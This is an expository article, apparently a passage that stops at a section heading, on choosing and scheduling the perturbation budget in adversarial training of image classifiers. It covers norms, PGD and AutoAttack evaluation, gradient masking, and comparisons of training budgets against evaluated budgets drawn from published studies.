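# Choosing and scheduling the perturbation budget in adversarial training

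## What the perturbation budget is and how it enters training

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, to keep its predictions the same when an attacker makes small changes to the input. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the change to each image that most increases the model's loss, the number that training minimises. The model then learns from the changed image with its original label. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the size of that change. Most training code keeps ε constant, often at a value copied from earlier papers, but the value affects both the finished model's accuracy on ordinary images and how much tampering it withstands.

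An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by shifting its input values by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. They explained this using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n input values and the weights have average size m, then moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting each by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, therefore changes the total by about 96 times the average weight size. Neural networks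 are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation budget must specify a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation δ. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every value in the image by up to 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 budget allows a few large changes or many tiny ones.

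An l-infinity budget has no equivalent l2 budget. If an attack moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the change has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. But an attack with that l2 budget may move a single value by half the brightness range, which exceeds the l-infinity budget. Image budgets below, such as 8/255, are in the l-infinity norm unless the text names another.

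### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss low. The budget ε appears only in the inner maximum, where it limits the size of the perturbation. When ε is zero, the objective reduces to ordinary training. For any fixed weights, raising ε cannot decrease the inner maximum, because the larger set of perturbations contains the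 smaller one.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to find a good perturbation and computes the weight gradient at the perturbed image as if that perturbation were the true maximum. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) called the method the standard way to do adversarial training in practice.

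### One attack step in numbers

The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name it climbs the loss. For an l-infinity budget each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. A recent set-up, from *Ignition Phase* (2025), has a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 20 steps from a random starting point.

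With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value of 120 on the 0–255 scale can move anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125. If the gradient of the loss with respect to this value is positive, a brighter pixel raises the loss, so the attack adds the step size of 2 and reaches 127. If the next gradient is also positive, the step reaches 129, which is outside the budget, and the projection returns the value to 128. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. For a pixel with an original value of 252, the budget allows 244 to 260, but an image can't store values above 255, so the attack clips anything higher to 255. The attack updates all 3,072 values in the image at once, and after its last step the model takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image.

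ε sets the range of the random start and the limit that the projection enforces. The l-infinity attack uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. The l2 attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation that exceeds the budget without changing its direction. For example, under a budget of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.6 loses a sixth of its length. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes both versions as steepest ascent under the norm in question.

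The step size and the number of steps limit how much of the budget an attack can use. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with seven steps of 2 at a budget of 8. Those steps cover 14 levels, enough to reach either edge of the budget from the original value. With a budget of 16 and the same steps, an attack that started from the unaltered image could not reach the edge. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, instead takes one step of the full size ε.

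### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and margin

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. This definition of robust accuracy comes from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models.

The margin describes a single input. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the model wrong:

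$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that the model misclassifies } x+\delta$$

An input that the model already gets wrong has a margin of zero.

A model is robust on an input at budget ε exactly when the input's margin is greater than ε, so robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs with margins above ε. If three test images have margins of 0, 5/255 and 12/255, clean accuracy is two out of three. Robust accuracy is still two out of three at a budget of 4/255, but it falls to one out of three at 8/255 and to zero at 16/255. A published robust accuracy is one point on a curve that starts at the model's clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows.

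### Training budget and evaluated budget

The symbol ε can mean two different quantities. The training budget limits the attack used during training. The evaluated budget limits the attack on the finished model and is part of any robustness claim about that model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that fooling a model with a larger perturbation does not refute a claim that it is robust up to an l2 distance of 1.5.

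Most papers set the training budget equal to the evaluation budget, and RobustBench scores models under the same kind of threat they were trained against. This choice follows naturally from the objective, since minimising the worst-case loss at 8/255 minimises a stand-in for the model's errors at 8/255. However, training only approximates the inner maximum, and it uses a finite set of images and a network of limited size. Any of these can shift the training budget that gives the highest score at a fixed evaluation budget.

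In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained models with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then attacked both models at budgets above and below those used in training. Accuracy at smaller budgets was equal or better, as it must be for a fixed model under a competent attack. The MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

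Methods must be evaluated at the same attack budget for a fair comparison, because robust accuracy is so sensitive to it (*Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, 2026). Older results often use different budgets. The survey by Bai and colleagues lists CIFAR-10 accuracies at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 in a single column, so those figures can't be used to rank the methods.

### Where the conventional budgets come from

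The table lists the most common evaluation budgets. RobustBench uses the CIFAR values and the l-infinity value for ImageNet. The MNIST value follows Mądry and colleagues, and Croce and Hein use the l2 value for ImageNet in their tests.

| Dataset | l-infinity budget | l2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3 |

Some papers write 0.031 for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255 rounded down.

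The MNIST budget has the clearest origin. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, reasoning that each MNIST pixel is essentially "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should handle shifts within a band of width 0.5, as people easily do. Mądry and colleagues raised the budget to 0.3. They also pointed out that 0.5 is a hard ceiling, because an attack that can change every pixel by more than that can turn any image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could then do better than guess.

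The first perturbation budget used on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, but Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to rescaled data, so it does not translate directly into pixel levels. The current budget of 8/255 comes from Mądry and colleagues, who used 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and wanted a set of perturbations that captures perceptual similarity between images. RobustBench adopted thresholds already established in the literature, and 8/255 is now accepted largely because earlier work used it.

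The budget for ImageNet took longer to settle. By 2019 the norm was 16/255. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) argued that this was too large, and showed a photograph of a bobsled in which an attack of that size had removed the kerb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. The 2021 survey by Bai and colleagues still lists ImageNet results at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

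Researchers say the budget should be small so that people hardly notice the change and the correct label stays the same. *SORA* (2026) gives both reasons for reducing the budget to 3/255 on TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale tissue images, while keeping 8/255 on its other datasets. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 as its main setting and reports slightly lower test accuracy for robust models when the training budget rises to 8/255.

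Requiring a perturbation to be invisible can give a very different budget from requiring only that it leave the label unchanged. A change of 0.3 on MNIST is about 76 grey levels, which anyone can see, so only the unchanged label justifies it. For CIFAR-10, *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) puts the limit of visibility at 16 levels and the point where the class becomes severely altered at 30. Those estimates come from looking at pictures, not from a study with human subjects. If they are roughly right, 8/255 is well inside both limits for a typical image, but some images change their true label within that budget. Ding and colleagues say the choice of ε is generally arbitrary because it rests on assumptions about what people can see that do not always hold.

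These budget values don't apply outside image benchmarks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) treat the right set of perturbations as dependent on the domain. Carlini and colleagues give malware as an example where the size of the change may not matter, because the attacker can alter any number of bytes as long as the program still works and escapes detection. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to justify the bound. Even for images, they regard norm-bounded attacks as a limited model of real threats, useful mainly because a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

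### Why a PGD score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over all perturbations in the budget, but PGD tries only a few. Any adversarial example it finds shows that the model fails on that input, but it can miss examples that exist, so the measured accuracy is at least as high as the true one. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound, which according to Croce and colleagues is often far below the true value. Computing the exact value is NP-hard for norm-bounded attacks, even on a network with a single layer.

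Measured robustness at a fixed budget depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty.

More steps do not always help, though. Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness scores to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to plateau after a few iterations, whatever size is chosen. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but can make the gradient vanish in computer arithmetic, so that PGD has no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a model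 look more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but 40.22% against a wider set of attacks.

That wider set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step size of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
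- Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the gap between the leading output scores by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the outputs has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error and so estimates the margin.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients and can expose a model that hides them.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier attacks, and an image counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied these attacks to 49 deterministic models from published defences. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had a modest drop, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

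AutoAttack also gives an upper bound, but a tighter one. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test, and RobustBench flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable and invites attacks designed for the particular model. For the top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in the RobustBench paper, an additional attack lowered the score only from 66.58% to 66.56%, so the bound can be very tight when a defence does not obstruct gradients. Nobody knows the true minimum for large networks, so AttackBench, the test bed for attacks described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), compares each attack with the best perturbation that any of the tested attacks found.

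*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, though it repeats an older warning that testing at a single fixed ε can make a failed attack look like real robustness. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* uses AutoAttack for its main score and runs PGD with 20 and 100 steps to check whether the attack has converged.

### What remains to be decided

The evaluated budget usually comes from a benchmark or an analysis of what an attacker could do, while the practitioner chooses the training budget. If the training budget is constant, the simplest decision is whether to set it equal to, below or above the evaluated budget. Ding and colleagues describe the risk that the model will lack robustness if ε is too small and accuracy if it is too large.

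The budget ε in the objective can also change with the training step. One reason to start with a low budget is that Mądry and colleagues found that small networks failed to learn when trained against a strong attack from the first step. These networks predicted one fixed class for every image, although the same networks learned well on clean data.

Finally, the budget can differ between training images, with a separate εᵢ in each inner maximum. With a single constant, every image gets the same budget, even though a clear image of a truck may tolerate a large perturbation and a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog may tolerate very little.

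## Training at a smaller or larger budget than the one evaluated

For some simple classification problems, training at the evaluated budget is provably best. Deep networks do not meet the conditions of the proof, and in experiments on them the best training budget has sometimes equaled the evaluated one and sometimes been smaller or larger.

### A linear case where the matched budget is best

Suppose two equally common classes are labelled +1 and −1, and each input has 101 independent Gaussian features with variance 1. In class +1, the first feature has a mean of 1 and the other 100 have a mean of 0.1. In class −1, the means have the opposite sign. Tsipras and colleagues used a similar combination of one strong feature and many weak ones to study the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

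A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. With an l-infinity budget of ε, the attacker does most damage by moving every feature by ε against its weight, which lowers the total for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If μᵢ is the mean of feature i in class +1, robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\mu_i-\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right)$$

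where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) found the linear weights that maximise this accuracy. Each weight is the feature's mean moved towards zero by ε, and any mean within ε of zero becomes zero. If an attacker can shift a feature with a mean of 0.1 by 0.05, the feature is worth no more than an unattacked one with a mean of 0.05, and at a budget of 0.1 it is worth nothing. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) adds that the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes of this kind is linear, so a curved boundary would not help.

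With a training budget of 0, the classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.1. With a budget of 0.05, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. With a budget of 0.1, they are 0.9 and 0, so the classifier ignores the weak features.

For the classifier trained and attacked at 0.05, the weights times the means sum to 0.95 × 1 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.45. The absolute weights sum to 5.95, so the attack subtracts 0.05 × 5.95, or about 0.30, leaving about 1.15. Dividing that by the length of the weight vector, 1.07, gives 1.07 again, so the accuracy is Φ(1.07), or about 85.8%. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

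| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 0.05 | Attacked at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 84.7% | 73.8% |
| 0.05 | 91.2% | 85.8% | 78.7% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% |

Training at the evaluation budget gives the highest accuracy in every column, but the loss from a mismatch varies. Against an attack of 0.05, training with no attack lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points relative to the matched budget. Training at 0.1 lowers it by 2.9 points, because the model discards a hundred features that still carry some information. Clean accuracy falls by less than one point as the training budget rises from 0 to 0.05, then by seven points from 0.05 to 0.1.

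Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect on real data when they trained linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier used even pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

The result depends on the norm. An l2 attack lowers the total by ε times the length of the weight vector, regardless of the vector's direction, so the best direction is the same at every budget. Dobriban and colleagues proved that with two balanced classes, the classifier with the best clean accuracy is also the most robust under an l2 attack, so the training budget makes no difference. If one class is more common than the other, the best boundary moves as the budget grows.

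A third class can make it change abruptly. In one of their examples, three overlapping Gaussian classes lie along a line, and the middle one accounts for 30% of the data. The most robust classifier never predicts the middle class, although the classifier with the highest clean accuracy does predict it.

### Where the proof stops applying

In the linear case, training at the evaluation budget gives the best result almost by definition, because it maximises the quantity that the test measures. This requires knowing the true means, finding the exact worst perturbation and finding the best weights for it. Training a deep network meets none of these conditions, and it also minimises cross-entropy instead of the number of errors.

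Limited data alone can change the best training budget. Suppose someone estimates the 101 means from 100 labelled examples. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the weak means themselves. Under an attack of 0.05, accuracy averages about 80.5% if they shrink the estimates by 0.05 and nearly 82% if they shrink them by 0.1. The larger training budget now does better because it removes more of the features whose estimated means are mostly noise.

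In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) derived exact clean and adversarial errors when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Both errors depend on the attack budget and the ratio of features to examples.

Training a neural network with a larger budget can make overfitting worse. *CAT* (2020) describes a VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a large budget. Its robust error on the training images was almost zero at every smaller budget, but the gap between its training and test accuracy was wider than after training with a smaller budget. The paper notes that a large budget would always be the best choice if only training error mattered, because robustness at a large budget implies robustness at every smaller one.

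*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) measured robust overfitting during training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. After about epoch 100, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images, and it fell faster when ε was larger. According to the paper's theory, the rate of the fall is between ε√T and εT for T training steps, up to constant factors.

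According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), larger budgets worsen overfitting up to about 8/255 and lessen it beyond that. The paper compared CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. At the larger budgets, the models learned fewer of the features that several classes share and so had fewer to forget late in training, which is why less overfitting here doesn't mean a better model.

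Limits in the data can make the best training budget larger than the evaluated one, because a larger budget suppresses noise, or smaller, because a smaller budget reduces the gap between training and test images. Experiments are needed to determine the direction and size of the difference.

### How a training step changes the margin

Ding and colleagues make a different argument, starting from the margin of a single training image. Their loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so it is negative when the model is right, zero on the decision boundary and positive when the model is wrong.

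Their Theorem 3.1 considers a training step that lowers the worst loss within the training budget. Let ρ be that worst loss before the step. Afterwards, an attacker needs at least as large a perturbation as before to push the loss up to ρ. What this does for the margin depends on where the training budget lies:

- If the budget equals the margin, ρ is zero. The distance to a loss of ρ is then the margin itself, so the step enlarges the margin or at worst leaves it unchanged.
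- If the budget is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative. An attacker reaches that loss before reaching the boundary, so the step raises a lower bound on the margin.
- If the budget is larger than the margin, ρ is positive. An attacker reaches that loss only after crossing the boundary, so the step raises an upper bound on the margin, and the margin itself may shrink.

For example, an image might have a margin of 5 and a loss that rises by 1 for each unit of distance, so that the loss is −5 at the image, 0 at distance 5 and 3 at distance 8. Training at a budget of 8 might lower the loss at distance 8 to 2 and move the point where it reaches 3 out to distance 10. The loss might also become steeper near the image and cross zero at distance 4. The distance at which the loss reaches 3, which is an upper bound on the margin, would then have grown from 8 to 10, while the margin itself would have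 shrunk from 5 to 4.

With a budget of 3, the worst loss starts at −2. If the step moves the point where the loss reaches −2 out to distance 4, the new margin must be more than 4. The new margin could still be less than the original 5, because raising a lower bound on the margin does not guarantee that the margin grows, but it cannot fall to near zero.

The theorem assumes that the training step lowers the worst-case loss on the image in question, whereas a real step lowers the average loss over a batch and can raise the loss on some of its images. The theorem also requires the exact worst-case perturbation and the score-gap loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Ding and colleagues derive only an approximate version, which holds only for budgets no larger than a slightly stricter form of the margin.

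No constant budget is best for a whole dataset, because any constant is below the margins of some images and above those of others. In a run on CIFAR-10 with a constant l2 budget of 2.5, many of the 500 training images tracked had margins that stayed close to zero throughout. At the end, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, while others had grown past 2.5. This is roughly what one would expect if training reliably helps an image only once its margin has reached the budget.

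### Constant budgets on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary PGD at constant budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255, and attacked each at eight budgets. For each image, they ran ten PGD attacks from random starting points on the model itself, then tried 310 perturbations that PGD had found on the 31 other models in the comparison. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all 320 perturbations. This was a demanding test for its time, but it did not include AutoAttack.

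| Training budget | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 0.22% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 1.54% |
| 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.11% | 10.00% | 9.69% | 8.68% |

The models trained at 8/255 and 16/255 differ by only 0.38 points in accuracy when attacked at 8/255. Doubling the training budget therefore did not meaningfully improve accuracy under that attack, and it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. The model trained at 16/255 is more than ten points ahead under attack at 16/255, but almost ten points behind at 4/255.

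Training this network at a larger budget therefore made it less accurate against small attacks. The accuracy of the model trained at 16/255 starts much lower than the other model's and falls more slowly as attacks get larger, and the two curves happen to cross close to 8/255.

The model trained at 24/255 collapsed during training and is about as accurate as random guessing on ten classes. Its 9.69% accuracy against a 24/255 attack is the highest in that column, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because every model in the column scores below the 10% expected from guessing.

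The table includes only three constant training budgets, which is too few to identify the best one for evaluation at 8/255. Two models whose training budgets differ by a factor of two score almost the same at 8/255, so training with a budget between theirs could well give a higher score than either.

### A sweep that favoured half the evaluated budget

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) got their best model by training at a smaller budget than the one evaluated. Their method perturbs the label as well as the image. It moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others, mostly to those with low predicted probability. It perturbs the image with a single large step towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability.

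CIFAR-10 models were trained at perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, and all were attacked at 8/255. The model trained at 4/255 was the most robust. Averaged over three training runs, training at 4/255 gave 93.0% clean accuracy and 57.6% accuracy against 200 steps of PGD with a margin-based loss, compared with 90.8% and 51.7% for training at 8/255.

With longer training, the smaller budget still gave higher accuracy under the same attack, 60.3% against 53.6%. On SVHN, the longer runs gave 58.5% for a budget of 4/255 and 48.9% for 8/255 under a 100-step attack. If these figures were reliable, halving the training budget would have improved both clean and robust accuracy.

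There are reasons to doubt Wang and Zhang's scores. They designed the method to make the gradient of the loss small, on the theory that small gradients make a model hard to attack, but small gradients can also cause gradient masking. The scores also depend a good deal on the attack. For the model trained at 4/255, accuracy fell 5.5 points, from 63.1% against 20 steps on the cross-entropy loss to 57.6% against 200 steps on the margin-based loss. For the model trained at 8/255, the same change of attack lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

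Testing a model with perturbations found on other models can expose misleading gradients. Wang and Zhang ran this test only on models trained at 8/255, not on the winning model, and they could not use AutoAttack because it did not yet exist.

Gradient masking may explain the poor result at 12/255. Wang and Zhang report that it occurred when they trained with a single-step attack at 12/255 or 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Newer single-step methods can have the same weakness. In a comparison in *SORA*, MultiGrad trained at 16/255 had 74.87% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy against ten-step PGD, while N-FGSM, another newer single-step method, still had 29.23% after training at the same budget. A sweep with a single-step attack therefore tests both the budget and whether the attack still works at that budget, so its optimum may not carry over to multi-step training.

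### Training slightly above the evaluated budget

The most careful test of a small change to the budget is in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020). They raised the training budget on CIFAR-10 by 10% and 20%, to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, but still evaluated at 8/255. They trained with ten PGD steps and evaluated with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, plus an attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

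The comparison used the CIFAR-10 training images, first alone and then with 500,000 extra web images labelled by an ordinary classifier. It also included TRADES, a training method that adds a penalty to the clean loss when a perturbation changes the model's predicted probabilities.

| Method and training budget | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Clean, extra images | Robust at 8/255, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
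| Standard, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Standard, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| Standard, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

Without extra data, training at a budget of 9.6/255 added one point of robust accuracy. Ten repeats of the run at 8/255 had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the extra images, the gain shrank to 0.36 points and the standard deviation was 0.25, so the gain could easily be noise. A gain that shrinks with more data would fit the linear example, where a larger budget helped by suppressing badly estimated features, but two data settings are weak evidence of such a trend.

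Gowal and colleagues found that raising the training budget did not improve TRADES as it did standard adversarial training. They suggest that TRADES already balances robustness against clean accuracy, so a larger ε adds little. Without extra data, standard adversarial training at 9.6/255 nearly matches TRADES at 8/255, which supports the idea that raising ε and switching to TRADES have much the same effect.

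Their final model was not trained with a larger budget. It combined TRADES with a larger network, a smoother activation function, a running average of the weights and the extra images, and scored 65.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a 2020 record that others have since passed. Each change to the network or the data helped about as much as the larger budget, or more. Averaging the weights, for example, added 1.41 points without extra data. Training at the evaluation budget remains common, and *SORA* compares training budgets on CIFAR-10 only as a side experiment.

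*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) makes a stronger case for training at a larger budget than the one evaluated. It trained models at budgets from 0 to 12 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at several strengths. At all four strengths plotted, the model with the lowest error had been trained at a larger budget than the attack's. But a ResNet-18 trained at 12, the largest budget, had an error up to 8% higher than the best model. The paper recommends "overdesigning", or raising the training budget above the expected attack until the error starts to rise.

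The models in that sweep all had clean accuracy of around 85%, so training with a larger budget reduced it very little. In the table from Ding and colleagues, clean accuracy dropped by 16 points between training budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. The recommendation to use a larger budget may not carry over to models that lose more clean accuracy as a result.

The difference can be large on an easier task. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing with pixel values from 0 to 1. The model trained at a budget of 0.1 had 86.02% clean accuracy, 72.98% accuracy under attack at 0.1, and only 8.35% at 0.2. The model trained at 0.2 had 84.43%, 75.26% and 68.24% respectively, so it was more accurate under attack at both budgets but lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy.

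The 60-point difference at 0.2 is large enough to show that the model trained at 0.1 has little protection beyond its own budget. The 2.3-point advantage at 0.1 is less certain. Durgule attacked with 20-step PGD from three random starts and did not use AutoAttack. Gradients at the start of an attack pointed in much less consistent directions on the model trained at 0.2 than on the model trained at 0.1, with average cosine similarities of 0.198 and 0.758, so PGD may have been less effective against the model trained at 0.2. Training also weighted clean and perturbed images equally, and early stopping used clean validation accuracy. These choices could have limited the robustness of either model.

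### Budgets that reach past a change of class

All these comparisons assume that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. If the budget is large enough to change an image's true class, training teaches the model to keep predicting the original class, which is now wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this fault excessive invariance.

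They tested this on MNIST. Their algorithm took a test digit, found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to resemble it as closely as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

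At a budget of 0.3, the standard evaluated budget for MNIST, the algorithm changed the label people gave to 21% of the digits, and the hand edits changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. People therefore read most of the hand-edited digits at 0.4 as a different number, but a model must still give them their original labels to score well at that budget.

On the digits whose label had changed at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. Both percentages come from only about 20 digits. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Robustness to ordinary attacks tends to stop at the training budget, but this fault extended beyond it. A model trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did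 on changes of 0.3 and above.

Even a correct proof of robustness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees the original label even when that label no longer fits the altered image. One published model was guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered within that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time.

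MNIST contains shortcuts that survive very large perturbations, so clean accuracy does not reveal the problem. For example, the number of bright pixels has little to do with what makes a digit an eight, yet it predicts that class fairly well in this dataset, even after perturbations of 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made the models agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still agreed less often than the undefended network.

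The evidence for colour photographs is less direct. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models were robust to large perturbations. They cite earlier studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images and a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower-curtain print. Both sizes are well above the usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Training at two or three times the evaluated budget would fall in that range, and some CIFAR-10 defences have aimed at 32/255.

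The same concern applies to the evaluated budget, since robust accuracy normally counts every change of prediction as an error, even one that follows a real change in the image. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separated errors from changes of prediction that follow a real change in the input, for linear classifiers. They allow the attacker only perturbations that leave the true rule's score for the input unchanged, so the perturbations must be at right angles to the true weights.

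For Gaussian data with noise-free labels, they find that the error under these restricted attacks at budget ε exactly equals the ordinary robust error at a smaller budget ρε. The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the model's weight vector remains after removing the part that lines up with the true weights. If ρ is one half, restricted attacks at 0.1 cause the same error as unrestricted ones at 0.05.

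As a model gets closer to the true rule, ρ shrinks, and more of the model's measured robust error comes from perturbations that changed the correct answer. Requiring perturbations to leave the true score unchanged is stricter than requiring them to keep the same label, because it also excludes those that move the score without crossing the boundary. The error that matters in practice therefore lies between the restricted figure and the ordinary one. Training a linear model at the full evaluated budget can thus prepare it for a stronger attacker than one who must leave the correct answer unchanged.

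## Using the budget to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy

Raising the training budget usually lowers clean accuracy and, up to a point, raises robust accuracy, so several budgets are defensible for anyone who cares about both. Training a few models at different budgets shows which ones are worth considering and how much each one lowers clean accuracy.

### Tracing the fixed-budget frontier

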